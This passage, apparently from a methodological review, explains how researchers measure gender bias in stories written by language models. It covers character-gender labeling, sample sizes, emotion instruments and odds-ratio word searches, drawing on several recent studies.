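In every language, the two larger models, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, used more relational adjectives in stories for girls. Qwen also associated words about intellect with boys, particularly in Arabic and Russian, while Llama associated agency with boys, most strongly in Japanese and Spanish. Qwen's overall pattern was similar across most languages. Llama's English pattern had little in common with its pattern in several other languages, and in some cases was reversed. Testing only in English would therefore have given a fair picture of Qwen's pattern in other languages but a poor one of Llama's.

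The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, showed almost no gender difference on these measures. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its limited vocabulary and generic plots rather than better training. If a model describes every child as kind and brave, for example, a count of adjectives will show no gender difference.

Grammatical gender can complicate both the prompt and the measurement. An English prompt can tell the model that it is a screenwriter without implying a gender, but a French one has to use either *un scénariste français* or *une scénariste française*. In Spanish, a good boy is *bueno* and a good girl is *buena*. Counting *bueno* and *buena* as separate words would produce a gender difference even between two otherwise identical stories.

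### Refusals and failed stories

In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, only 49.3 percent of the Swahili stories passed an automatic check that they were in Swahili. The figure was 31.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, although the researchers report that the larger models maintained high quality across languages. The Swahili results cover only the stories that passed, which may differ from those that failed.

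A refusal or a failed story is missing data. Counting it as a story with no agency words would make the model's writing look more passive than it is. Excluding these outputs, as Muthukumarana and colleagues did, avoids bias only if they are unrelated to what the study measures. If a model refuses to write about women in dangerous places but writes about men there, the remaining stories will make women's lives look safer.

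Missing stories could change a study's conclusion. Suppose 1,000 open-gender requests yield 900 usable stories, of which 495, or 55 percent, are about women. The true share would be 49.5 percent if all the missing stories would have been about men, and 59.5 percent if all would have been about women. Researchers therefore can't rule out an even split without some assumption about the failures.

Regenerating unacceptable stories completes the dataset but can hide the model's failures. Kumar and colleagues regenerated faulty texts until they had a valid one for every prompt. Muthukumarana and colleagues allowed up to three more attempts when a story had the wrong length, and added a correction asking for 150 to 200 words, so some of their stories came from a slightly different prompt. Researchers who regenerate stories should report the number of failures and retries for each gender.

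### How many stories are enough

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new wording raises the share of female main characters from 50 to 55 percent. A common standard is 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of stories needed for each wording is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

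Here p₁ is 0.50, p₂ is 0.55 and p̄, their average, is 0.525. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen false-alarm risk and power. The formula gives about 1,565 stories per wording, or 3,130 in total. Detecting a rise to 60 percent would take only 388 per wording. Su and colleagues collected thirty stories for each place. With thirty per condition, the share would have to rise from 50 to about 84 percent to be detected with the same power. Samples of that size are useful mainly when researchers pool many places.

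The formula assumes that the stories are independent, but stories from the same prompt often resemble one another. Kumar and colleagues generated five texts from each of 36 prompts about one occupation and found the five almost identical in overall meaning. To allow for this, researchers multiply the required number by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of stories per prompt and ρ measures how similar they are in the outcome of interest, here the main character's gender. It is 0 if stories from one prompt are no more alike than stories from different prompts, and 1 if they always agree.

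With five stories per prompt and a ρ of 0.1, the researcher needs 2,191 stories per wording instead of 1,565, written from about 440 prompts. With thirty stories per prompt, the researcher needs about 6,100 stories per wording but only about 200 prompts. If ρ were 1, repeating a prompt would add no information, and the researcher would need 1,565 different prompts for each wording. These could vary the setting or the plot, as long as both wordings use the same set.

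## Counting who appears when the prompt leaves gender open

When a prompt leaves gender open, the simplest measure is how many of the model's characters are female and how many are male. The split depends heavily on the kind of character. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote almost no female animals in one study, but a large majority of its characters were women in another study, of people at work. Stories rarely state a character's gender outright, so these counts are only as good as the method used to determine it.

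### Reading a character's gender

In English, pronouns are the usual clue to a character's gender. For *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories* (2024), Spillner counted "she", "he" and "they" in GPT-3.5's stories about a day in somebody's working life, and took the most frequent pronoun as the main character's. This was right in all 90 stories that Spillner checked by hand, because GPT-3.5 nearly always wrote about a single named person. The exceptions, which Spillner labeled by hand, were mostly stories in which two people worked together, so "they" outnumbered the other pronouns.

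Counting works less well when a story has several characters, and it fails when the main character is the narrator and appears only as "I". Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) therefore used names instead in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*. Their prompt asked for the main character's full name, and software inferred a gender from it. The inferred gender matched a human label in 98.77 percent of 3,000 stories. However, this method can't identify non-binary characters, and it may count a woman named Alex as a man.

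Gendered nouns and titles, such as "king" or "Mrs.", help identify a character's gender when pronouns are scarce, but "his mother" adds a female word to a story about a boy. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) combined pronouns with titles and a few terms for non-binary people. Their method was more than 99.6 percent accurate for each gender when tested on texts whose prompts had specified the gender, but these may be easier to label than the open-gender texts the researchers wanted to study.

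Coreference resolution means working out which words refer to the same character. In "The pig met the farmer at the gate, and she gave it an apple," a pronoun count finds one "she" and one "it". Coreference software should link "she" to the farmer and "it" to the pig. The software relies on context and can have its own gender biases. If it links "she" to a mechanic less readily than "he", it will undercount female mechanics, and researchers may blame the model that wrote the stories.

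In *Neutrality Bites*, the University of Washington study of animal stories, Finkley, Li and Walsh used a coreference program called FastCoref to label the animals' gender, and checked 200 of the labels, 50 of each kind. All 50 masculine labels were correct, but only 40 of the 50 feminine ones were; in the other ten stories the animal had no gender. If the same share of all 513 feminine labels were wrong, the true number would be about 410, or 1.7 percent of the stories instead of 2.2. Small errors matter most for rare categories. When 2 characters in 100 are female, mislabeling 1 percent of the others as female inflates the count by about half.

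### Easy stories and disputed ones

In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right. They found that the order in which such a model fills in words can change who appears in its stories. They also compared pronoun counting with a model annotator, a language model that labels stories in place of a person. The stories were about 80 words long and featured people in 60 occupations. Two of the researchers labeled 300 stories without seeing the automatic labels, and a third settled the 18 disagreements.

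| Stories | Model annotator correct | Pronoun rules correct |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ordinary stories | 98.5% | 91.0% |
| 100 disputed stories | 72% | 23% |

A story was disputed if the two methods gave different genders, or if only one of them gave a gender. About 7 percent of all the stories were disputed. Low scores are expected on these stories because at least one method must be wrong about each, but the model annotator was right three times as often as the other method.

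The two methods also made different kinds of error. Most of the pronoun rules' errors came from counting other characters' pronouns, which can cause a woman to be counted as a man. Of the model annotator's 28 errors on disputed stories, 22 were answers of "unclear", and only one gave the opposite gender. In all three of its errors on ordinary stories, it labeled a non-binary character "unclear". A model annotator may therefore barely change the ratio of women to men while leaving the few non-binary characters out of the count.

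Poor labels can also hide a real difference. For one of the diffusion models, the study's main effect was clear with the model annotator's labels, but with labels from the pronoun rules it shrank by almost half and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

### Talking animals

In the animal study, Finkley and colleagues gave the model an opening in which a talking animal announces that it must go somewhere, and asked for a continuation of up to three sentences. They used seven animals and four places (a farm, a kitchen, a river and a store), and generated 50 continuations of each opening at every temperature they tried, 23,800 in all. The animal was masculine in 40.6 percent of the stories and feminine in 2.2 percent. In the other 57.2 percent, the model used "it" or just repeated a phrase such as "the pig".

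For comparison, they used a survey in which 1,327 people continued nearly the same line. The survey came from *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), an article in The Pudding about animals in children's books.

| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
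| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Survey participants | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

The last column uses a different denominator. There were 9,673 masculine stories and 513 feminine ones. Masculine stories made up 41 percent of all 23,800 stories, which is how often someone requesting such a story would get a male animal. They made up 95 percent of the 10,186 stories with a gendered animal, which is how often the models chose male when they gave the animal a gender. The choice of denominator also changes the ranking of the models. Claude had the largest share of feminine animals among all its stories, but among gendered animals alone, OLMo's share was twice Claude's.

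Cats made up 53 percent of the feminine animals. Of 3,400 bears, only eight were female. The models' skew toward male animals also appears in human writing. UW News reports that, of the 13 most common animals in 300 popular children's books, all except cats, ducks and birds were more often male.

These percentages come from a narrow set of prompts, just 28 openings that differ only in the animal and the place.

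### Does neutrality erase women?

Finkley and colleagues argue that avoiding gender can still be unfair. If nearly all the characters given a gender are male, a child who hears many such stories will meet male animals and ungendered ones but hardly any females. They also don't see the neutral stories as a gain for non-binary people, because the pronoun was nearly always "it". They would rather have models distribute genders more equally among characters than withhold gender.

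One objection is that English speakers ordinarily call an animal "it". The survey partly supports this, since people used no gendered pronoun in 47 percent of their stories and in 64 percent of those about birds. Ordinary usage therefore explains much of the models' neutrality. But the models also differed from people in ways that depended on the animal. In stories set at the river, the only setting the survey used, 89 percent of the models' cats had no gender, compared with 53 percent of people's. For dogs, the models' share was lower than people's, at 36 percent compared with 43 percent.

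In the river stories, only 2.8 percent of the models' animals were feminine, compared with 13.4 percent of people's. Part of this gap arises because the models left more animals without a gender. They gave a gender to 34.4 percent of their animals. If a quarter of those had been female, as in the survey, females would have made up 8.7 percent of the total. The extra neutrality therefore accounts for the drop from 13.4 to 8.7 percent, and the larger drop from 8.7 to 2.8 percent comes from a stronger preference for males among the gendered animals.

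Results for individual models are consistent with this. OLMo was by far the most neutral model, but the animals it did gender were split between male and female much as people's were. GPT-5.1 was less neutral than people and still made only 1.8 percent of its animals female, so neutrality can't explain the shortage in its stories. The argument is a persuasive warning that a model can avoid gender most of the time and still leave females out, but a less persuasive explanation of why they are missing.

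The comparison with people is inexact because the survey introduced the task as a study of "predictive tendencies", asked what the animal did, and drew volunteers from The Pudding's audience. The reason the models are so neutral is also uncertain. Walsh told UW News that AI companies may be using neutrality to avoid gender bias, but called this a hypothesis. The researchers chose animals partly because they expected that developers had not adjusted their models for such stories. Both ideas can be right only if neutrality learned for other kinds of text carries over to stories about animals.

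Readers may also assume a character's gender when the text doesn't specify it. The Pudding's article begins with its author showing children "Mr. Frog" in a pond, then wondering why the frog had to be a "he".

### Traits that shift the balance

Researchers can also specify a trait and see which gender the model adds. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, had five models write 148,082 stories simple enough for a three-year-old. The prompts included one, two or six items from a list of 25 traits and three types of ending, except for about 29,000 that included none of these. Psychologists have linked most of the traits to gender stereotypes, such as "caring" and "gossiping" for women and "reckless" and "leadership" for men.

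Masoudian and colleagues did not identify a main character. They counted gendered names and other words from a list of 14,255, and calculated for each story:

gap = male share of gendered words − female share of gendered words

A story with 15 male words and 5 female ones has a gap of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and a balanced story has a gap of 0.

When the prompt included no trait, four of the five models had average gaps between 0.39 and 0.47, so around 70 percent of their gendered words were male. The smallest model, DeepSeek's R1 7B, was close to balanced. When the prompt included one trait, the other four models' gaps fell to between 0.15 and 0.28. Masoudian and colleagues conclude that adding traits reduces the bias towards men, whichever gender the traits are associated with.

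The fall may have another cause. Only the prompts with traits said that the story should be "about humans", so some of the stories from the other prompts may have been about animals, which models tend to make male. Adding "about humans" to every prompt would test this explanation.

Comparing one trait with another avoids this problem. GPT-4o's average gap was about 0.30 higher for traits associated with men than for those associated with women. Among the three DeepSeek models, the difference grew with model size, from 0.03 to 0.20 to 0.37. The direction of these differences is more reliable than their exact values, because some of the published averages are inconsistent with each other. For the largest DeepSeek model, the average gap for all single-trait stories is 0.15, which is lower than the average for either group of traits. The few stories outside the two groups could not have lowered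 it that far.

Masoudian and colleagues report that two traits associated with the same gender generally had a stronger effect than one, while two with opposite associations largely canceled each other out. In GPT-4o, however, two traits produced smaller shifts than one.

The gap also depended on whether a trait was flattering. Compared with stories without traits, negative traits associated with men, such as "tyrannical", raised the gap by 0.25 on average, while positive ones, such as "leadership", lowered it by 0.10. The researchers link this to the "women-are-wonderful" effect, people's tendency to see women more positively than men. The words "about humans" could explain part of the 0.10 drop, but not the difference between flattering and unflattering traits. In GPT-4o's stories, recklessness shifted the balance towards male words 95 percent of the time, compared with only 31 percent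 for assertiveness.

These figures don't show which character has the trait. A story in which a boy bullies a girl can have the same gap as one in which a girl bullies a boy.

### Women in men's jobs

The results are very different for stories about people at work. Spillner used 66 professions, half of them stereotypically male according to human ratings and half stereotypically female, and analyzed 27 of GPT-3.5's stories about each. The main character was a woman in 1,171 stories and a man in 609. Women made up 97 percent of the doctors and at least 80 percent of the lawyers, astronauts and research scientists. Pilots and professors were about evenly divided, while carpenters and butchers were mostly men.

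In all but five of the stereotypically female professions, every main character GPT-3.5 wrote was a woman. The model therefore reversed the stereotype for some prestigious jobs but exaggerated it for hairdressers and nurses.

Spillner suspected that training on human feedback had overcorrected an earlier bias. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) complicates that explanation, because the base model it examined, which had not yet had any such training, already overrepresented women compared with US labor statistics in nearly all of 84 occupations.

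Later models also favored women. Chen and colleagues collected 75 stories for each of 106 occupations from each of ten models, including GPT-4o. Women were at least 80 percent of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five. The share of men in GPT-4o's stories was on average 19 percentage points below their share in the US workforce. The prompts asked for a full name, which probably made gender-neutral characters rare, but that can't explain why the names were mostly female.

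Chen and colleagues then ranked the occupations by their share of men and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. All ten models' rankings were closer to people's stereotypes than to the actual workforce. For the largest Gemma 2 model, tau was 0.72 with the stereotypes and 0.62 with the workforce. For GPT-4o the two figures were nearly the same, at 0.57 and 0.54.

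A model can raise the share of women in every occupation without changing this order. Suppose the share rises from 90 to 100 percent among nurses, from 40 to 80 among lawyers and from 5 to 20 among carpenters. Carpentry is still the most male of the three jobs and nursing the most female. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found a similar pattern in invented worker profiles for 41 occupations. Women were modestly overrepresented on average, while men were most overrepresented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians.

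### More women, described differently

A model can produce more women than men and still describe them differently. Mickel and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations. Some prompts left gender open, and others specified a woman, a man or a non-binary person. On average, the open prompts produced more women than men.

The researchers then looked for words that were significantly more common for one gender than the other within the same occupation. They did this separately for the open prompts and for those that specified a gender. To compare the resulting word lists, they used word embeddings to find, for each word on one list, the word closest in meaning on the other. They then averaged the distances between these pairs. The final score for a group, such as the women from open prompts, is:

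score = distance to the list for specified women − distance to the list for specified men

If the words for women from open prompts have an average distance of 0.30 from the list for specified women and 0.45 from the list for specified men, the score is −0.15. A negative score means the descriptions are more like those the model writes when the prompt asks for a woman than those it writes when the prompt asks for a man.

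Mickel and colleagues found that the scores for women and men differed significantly, so the models used gendered descriptions even when the prompt did not mention gender. Words related to "compassionate" and "empathetic" were among those more typical of women. On average, GPT-4o mini's descriptions resembled those of women and men specified in the prompt more closely than the older GPT-3.5's did.

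Many of these words are compliments, but they still fit a stereotype, and they appear more often if a model writes about more women but describes them the same way. Suppose a model describes half of its female doctors as compassionate and few of its male ones. If the number of women among 100 doctors rises from 20 to 80, the number of women described as compassionate rises from 10 to 40.

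## Measuring emotional tone

"Emotional tone" can mean how positive a story is, how much emotion it names, which emotions it names, or who feels them. The choice of measure can change the result, since a model might write happier stories about women than about men and still make women the only characters who worry. Many common instruments give one score for a whole text, so they can't detect a difference between two characters in the same story.

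### Running the instruments on one story

Here is the garage story again:

> "In the cold garage, Tom fixed the engine while Anna held the lamp, worried. 'Almost there,' he said. She smiled, relieved, as it roared."

A sentiment score measures how positive a text is. The simplest version subtracts the number of negative words from the number of positive ones. "Smiled" and "relieved" are positive and "worried" is negative, so the story scores +1. If the word list also counts "cold" as negative, the score falls to 0, even though "cold" describes the garage and not anyone's feelings.

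Researchers can use an emotion lexicon to measure how much emotion a text names, by counting the words that appear in the lexicon. The widely used NRC Emotion Lexicon links words to eight basic emotions, such as fear and joy, and to positive or negative sentiment. With a lexicon that contains "worried", "smiled" and "relieved", three of the story's 24 words count as emotion words. Tom probably says "Almost there" to reassure Anna, but the phrase contains no emotion word, so it isn't counted.

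Researchers can identify which emotions appear with an emotion classifier, a model trained on labeled examples to assign labels such as "fear" or "joy" to a passage. It would probably label the first sentence as fear and the last as joy. Researchers can also use a list of valence-arousal-dominance ratings, which score each word on pleasantness, intensity and implied control. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and intense, but anger implies more control, so these ratings separate two emotions that a sentiment score treats alike. "Worried" would rate low on control. "Roared" would rate high on intensity, even though it describes the engine.

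In character-level annotation, a person or a model lists each character's emotions, the words that show them and, ideally, what caused them. Tom's list for the garage story would be empty.

| Question | Instrument | Garage story | Same story with Tom and Anna swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| How positive is it? | Sentiment score | +1 | +1 |
| How much emotion does it name? | Emotion lexicon | 3 words in 24 | 3 words in 24 |
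| Which emotions? | Emotion classifier | Fear, then joy | Fear, then joy |
| Who feels them? | Character-level annotation | Anna: 3 words, Tom: 0 | Tom: 3 words, Anna: 0 |

Swapping Tom and Anna changes only the character-level result. If a model gave all the feelings to women in every story, the other three instruments would not detect it. They work better when each story has a single character, because most of the feelings then belong to that person and researchers can compare stories about women with stories about men.

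### Instruments that miss more of men's emotion

An instrument can also make more mistakes for one gender than for the other. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) tested lexicons, classifiers and language models on posts from TalkLife, a social network where users tag each post with their own mood. Error rates were consistently higher for men's posts. In a separate set of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events, human readers also chose the wrong emotion more often when the writer was a man (27.8 percent of the time) than when the writer was a woman (23.6 percent).

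Such errors can create a gender difference where none exists. If a tool misses a share e of women's emotional posts and a larger share e + Δ of men's, the apparent excess among women is:

apparent excess = (1 − e) ÷ (1 − e − Δ) − 1

Suppose equal shares of women and men write sad posts, and a tool misses 20 percent of the women's and 30 percent of the men's. It finds 80 sad posts by women for every 70 by men, so women appear to be sad 14 percent more often. Smirnov and colleagues found false differences of this kind above 10 percent in almost half of the combinations of tool and mood they examined. The differences were among the largest for posts tagged "lonely" and among the smallest for posts tagged "angry".

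These results concern the gender of authors, but in a story probe the same model writes about both Tom and Anna. The problem would occur here only if the model expressed male characters' feelings less openly, for example by writing that Tom grips the wrench harder but that Anna is "worried". Researchers can check this by labeling a sample of stories by hand and comparing how many emotions the tool misses for male and female characters.

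### Adjectives in very short stories

GPT-4 wrote thirty-word stories for Su and colleagues, including 1,860 with only a man and 1,860 with only a woman. The researchers ranked the adjectives in these stories by odds ratio, a measure of how much more common a word is in one group than in the other. They conclude that the model associates men with cold, somber and negative words, such as "gray" and "lonely", and women with vivid, sensory ones. They list sentiment among their measures but report no sentiment scores, so this conclusion is based on the adjectives and their own reading of some stories.

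The table shows how often some of these adjectives occurred. A dash means the researchers gave no count because the word was not among the most gendered adjectives for that type of place.

| Adjective | Public places: men | Public places: women | Private places: men | Private places: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lonely | 80 | 37 | 31 | 19 |
| old | 120 | 42 | 64 | 44 |
| gray | 13 | 6 | – | – |
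| soft | 12 | 28 | 6 | 23 |
| vibrant | 33 | 62 | 15 | 7 |
| melancholic | – | – | 6 | 10 |

The evidence is much stronger for some words than for others. If "lonely" were equally common in both groups, a split as uneven as 80 to 37 would occur about once in 10,000 trials, while a split as uneven as the 13 to 6 for "gray" would occur about once in six. "Vibrant" was more common in women's stories set in public places and in men's stories set in private ones. At home, "melancholic", "hollow" and "empty" were all somewhat more common in the stories about women. The counts support the narrower conclusion that GPT-4 made men's stories lonelier and women's softer in both types of place.

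An adjective count also doesn't show what the adjective describes, since "lonely" can describe a street as well as a man. And it misses feelings that other parts of speech express. As an example of women's emotional expression, Su and colleagues contrast a man who has whiskey and a cigar on a terrace with a woman who dances there in the moonlight. Her story ends with her "encroaching loneliness", which a count of the adjective "lonely" would miss.

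### Emotion words and positive sentences

In *From Individuals to Interactions*, Xu and Wang (2025) put a man and a woman in every story and measured their emotions separately. They tested six multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Each of the 1,440 prompts combined a picture of two people with a request for a story of about 500 words. The prompts specified a relationship, such as a couple or two teammates, and either a conflict or a joint task.

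Xu and Wang measured the amount of emotion by counting the NRC lexicon words associated with each character. They measured positivity by running a sentiment classifier on each character's sentences and calculating the share it labeled positive.

| Model | Emotion words per story, men minus women | Positive sentences, men | Positive sentences, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | −3.2 | 73.6% | 74.9% |
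| Phi-4 Multimodal | −3.0 | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | −3.0 | 76.1% | 79.0% |
| Janus-Pro 7B | −0.5 | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +4.6 | 52.7% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o | −1.5 | 75.3% | 79.4% |

Five of the models used more emotion words about women than about men. Gemini used more about men, but its sentences about women were more often positive. In the same stories, then, the gender described with more emotion words may not be the one described more positively.

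Averaged across relationships, Phi-4's sentences about women and men were positive almost exactly as often, because opposite differences canceled out. In stories about couples, relatives and close friends, sentences about women were positive 5.4 percentage points more often than sentences about men. In stories about equals such as teammates, sentences about men were positive 2.8 points more often. Smaller differences in the other relationships also favored men.

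The gender gaps in emotion words are small compared with the ordinary differences between two characters. Xu and Wang also had the four open models write about pairs of women and pairs of men, using some of the same scenarios. The two women in a story differed by 13.8 emotion words on average, and the two men by 13.7. In mixed pairs the average difference was larger, at 16.9. Most of the imbalance in a typical story therefore has nothing to do with gender.

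Attributing emotions to characters automatically is difficult. The software looked for sentences that mentioned a character by name and assigned each sentence to its grammatical subject. Applied literally to the garage story, this rule would skip "She smiled, relieved", which contains no name. Tom and Anna are both subjects in the story's first sentence, so the rule could assign "worried" to either of them.

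Xu and Wang tested whether the measurement tools favored one gender. They swapped the names, pronouns and other gendered words in the finished stories, repeated the measurements and matched the results to the original characters. The average gap in emotion words changed only from −1.1 to −1.3, and the gap in positive sentences from −1.8 to −1.6 points. Gendered words alone therefore don't explain the results, but this check can't detect attribution errors that stay the same after the swap.

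### Positive words can still stereotype

A story can describe a character in more positive words because she is kind, because she succeeds or because somebody rescues her, and a sentiment score doesn't distinguish between these reasons. In the garage story, both positive words describe Anna. She would score higher than Tom if each character were scored separately, but she is happy because he has fixed the engine.

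In Xu and Wang's study, the models also wrote a short profile of both characters before each story. The researchers counted the positive and negative personality words in these profiles. They also calculated what share of the words about warmth or competence were about warmth. If a model describes a woman as kind, caring, gentle and capable, and a man as kind, capable, clever and skilled, both get four positive words, but 75 percent of hers are about warmth, compared with 25 percent of his.

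The real profiles showed a milder version of this. Women and men differed by only about 0.02 in the average number of positive words minus negative ones, so a study that measured only positivity would have found the profiles almost equal. But in five of the six models, the share of warmth words was higher for women, by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points. Gemini was again the exception, with a higher share for men.

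Emotionally neutral traits can also have strong gender associations. In the stories for small children that Masoudian and colleagues collected, neutral traits associated with women lowered the lead of male words over female words by an average of 0.45, compared with stories where no trait was specified. Neutral traits associated with men raised it by 0.10. Both groups of traits are neutral, so the difference can't come from one being more flattering than the other.

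### Angry men and sad women

The best-known evidence on specific emotions comes from asking models questions rather than having them write stories. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told five models to take the role of a man or a woman and name the main emotion they would feel in a given situation. The 7,586 situations came from an international survey in which people described emotional events from their own lives. The models, which included GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, are now several generations old.

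The models output "anger" 13,173 times in the role of a man and 7,042 times in the role of a woman. "Sadness" was more common for women, at 10,635 against 6,886. Pride was also more common for men, and fear and joy were more common for women. The largest Llama 2 model attributed anger to men five times as often as to women. Mistral 7B showed the smallest differences overall, followed by GPT-4.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues interpret the pattern in terms of agency. Anger implies that a person deserves better and may do something about it, while sadness implies helplessness. Both emotions are negative, so the angry man and the sad woman would get similar sentiment scores, but dominance ratings could separate them.

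The survey also recorded the emotion each person had felt. One woman reported anger after a serious argument with someone dear to her. For that event, Llama 2 7B answered "sadness" as a woman and "anger" as a man. In a larger comparison using Llama 2 13B, the emotion in the survey matched only 46 percent of the "sadness" answers given as a woman and 51 percent of the "anger" answers given as a man.

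This is good evidence that the models misjudged particular events in a stereotyped direction. It is weaker evidence about how often women and men feel each emotion, because survey respondents gave examples of seven preset emotions. If everyone describes one event that made them angry and one that made them sad, the totals can't show whether women or men are angry more often in daily life.

Herbert, Sun and colleagues found much less gender bias in a later test of six models, including GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B, published in February 2026 as *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*. They took 1,000 written descriptions of photographs, made matching versions about a man and a woman, and asked the models which of 26 emotions the person probably felt. None of the models showed a significant gender difference for anger or sadness.

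Only four of the 155 tests that Herbert and colleagues ran were significant at the usual 5 percent level. About eight would probably be significant by chance even if gender made no difference, so the four results are poor evidence for their conclusion that three of the models were biased on at least one emotion.

They are also poor evidence that the bias has gone, because the tests compared totals and ignored the matching. Suppose a model chooses anger for 50 of the 1,000 men and 42 of the 1,000 women, and the male counterparts of those 42 women all get anger too. Comparing 50 with 42 gives a p-value of about 0.4, so the difference could easily be chance. But in eight pairs the model chose anger for the man and not for the woman, and in no pair did it do the reverse. If differences in either direction were equally likely, all eight would go the same way less than 1 percent of the time. A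 test designed for matched pairs would detect this.

McKenna and Tshuma (2026) ran a small exercise with newer chatbots, giving 112 story prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. *He’s tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, their newspaper commentary, reports that men in the stories got plans, ambitions and futures, while women got emotions, relationships and caregiving. If the exercise produced 112 stories, half about each gender, it could reliably detect a large difference, such as an emotion that appears in 50 percent of the men's stories and 75 percent of the women's. It could not detect differences as small as those in the bedtime stories for sons and daughters, or rank the four chatbots with only 28 stories from each. The exercise illustrates the pattern well but doesn't measure how common it is.

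### Do the findings conflict?

Su and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote lonelier stories about men, while Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that several models, including GPT-4, linked sadness with women. Two invented sentences show how both can be true. "An old man waited alone on a gray street" is bleak but names no emotion. "She wept, then laughed in the soft light" is less bleak, but only here is the character openly sad. The tasks also differed, because a model asked to name a man's emotion has to choose one, while a model writing a story about him can leave his feelings out. To test whether the findings really conflict, researchers would need to measure both the general mood and each character's feelings in the same set of stories.

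The difference between the 2024 and 2026 results is harder to interpret. The later models may be less biased, but the later test also described a visible scene, allowed several answers and asked about another person instead of assigning the model a role. Running the original questions on the newer models would separate these explanations.

Gemini's result is a clearer disagreement, because all six multimodal models received the same prompts and Xu and Wang measured them with the same instruments. But part of it may reflect how much Gemini wrote about each character. Its men were the grammatical subject 14 percent more often than its women, which would give them more emotion words even if Gemini used such words at the same rate for both. That can't explain the opposite gap in the two Qwen models, where men were also the subject slightly more often but women still got about three more emotion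 words. Dividing each character's emotion words by the number of words about that character would show how much of the difference remains.

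## Measuring word choice

Researchers can compare the vocabulary of two sets of stories in two main ways. They can search for the words whose frequencies differ most, or choose a lexicon in advance and count only the words in it. A search can turn up differences that nobody expected, while a lexicon is better for testing a particular stereotype, such as the idea that boys' stories have more agency.

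### Searching for words that differ

The usual measure for a search is the odds ratio. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, used it to compare the words in reference letters that language models wrote for men and women. Su and colleagues adopted it for their stories about 62 urban places. For an adjective such as "soft", their formula is:

odds ratio = (uses of "soft" ÷ uses of all other adjectives, in men's stories) ÷ (uses of "soft" ÷ uses of all other adjectives, in women's stories)

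An odds ratio above 1 means the word is more typical of men's stories, and one below 1 means it is more typical of women's. In private places, "soft" appeared 6 times in the men's stories and 23 times in the women's, and the published odds ratio is 0.253.

That number comes from a slightly different calculation, which compares stories instead of adjectives. GPT-4 wrote 570 stories about men in private places and 570 about women. Dividing 6 by the other 564 stories gives 0.0106, dividing 23 by the other 547 gives 0.0420, and their ratio is 0.253. If no story used the word twice, each quotient is the odds that a story contains "soft", whereas the formula uses the odds that an adjective is "soft". The two methods would probably rank the words similarly, but their values are not interchangeable.

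In stories set in public places, the search found that the adjective most typical of women was "resilient", which appeared 28 times in women's stories and 7 times in men's. This was a surprising result, and a lexicon of words about warmth or beauty would have missed it. The word does not necessarily present the women as powerful, because a resilient character needs something to endure. One of GPT-4's stories begins, "Fragile and resilient, the woman in the hospital writhed, battling pain." "Fragile" was also more common in the women's stories.

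### The problem of rare words

A word that appears once in the men's stories and four times in the women's has an odds ratio of about 0.25, almost the same as the ratio for "resilient". But one more story about a man could double the lower count, so the ratio means very little. A word that never appears in the men's stories has an odds ratio of 0, however rare it is in the women's, and if a word never appears in the women's, the calculation requires dividing by zero.

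One solution is to add 1 to each count. Islam (2026) did this in *Who Gets Which Message?*, a study of climate messages that models wrote for different audiences. In Islam's example, "driven" makes up 25 of 500 adjectives in messages for men and 10 of 600 in messages for women. The odds ratio is then (26 ÷ 476) ÷ (11 ÷ 591), or 2.93, although the paper prints 2.47. Without the adjustment, it would be 3.11. The adjustment matters more for rarer words. For example, it changes counts of 1 and 4 into 2 and 5.

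Another solution is to leave out rare words. *Shirtless and Dangerous* (2016), a study of an online fiction-writing community, calculated odds ratios only for the 1,000 most common verbs and adjectives.

A third solution is to rank words by how certain the difference is as well as how large. The simplest version divides the logarithm of the odds ratio by its approximate standard error:

z = ln(odds ratio) ÷ √(1/a + 1/b)

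Here a and b are the word's counts in the two groups. The absolute value of z is about 3.3 for "resilient", with counts of 7 and 28, but only 1.2 for a word with counts of 1 and 4, so "resilient" now ranks far higher. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn proposed the full method in 2008, which also adds the word's count in a background collection of texts to both a and b. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) applies this method to generated stories about caste and religion, using all the stories combined as the background.

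Even with this correction, some words will differ by chance because a search compares hundreds of them at once. Researchers can guard against this by finding the words that differ in one half of the stories and checking whether they also differ in the other half.

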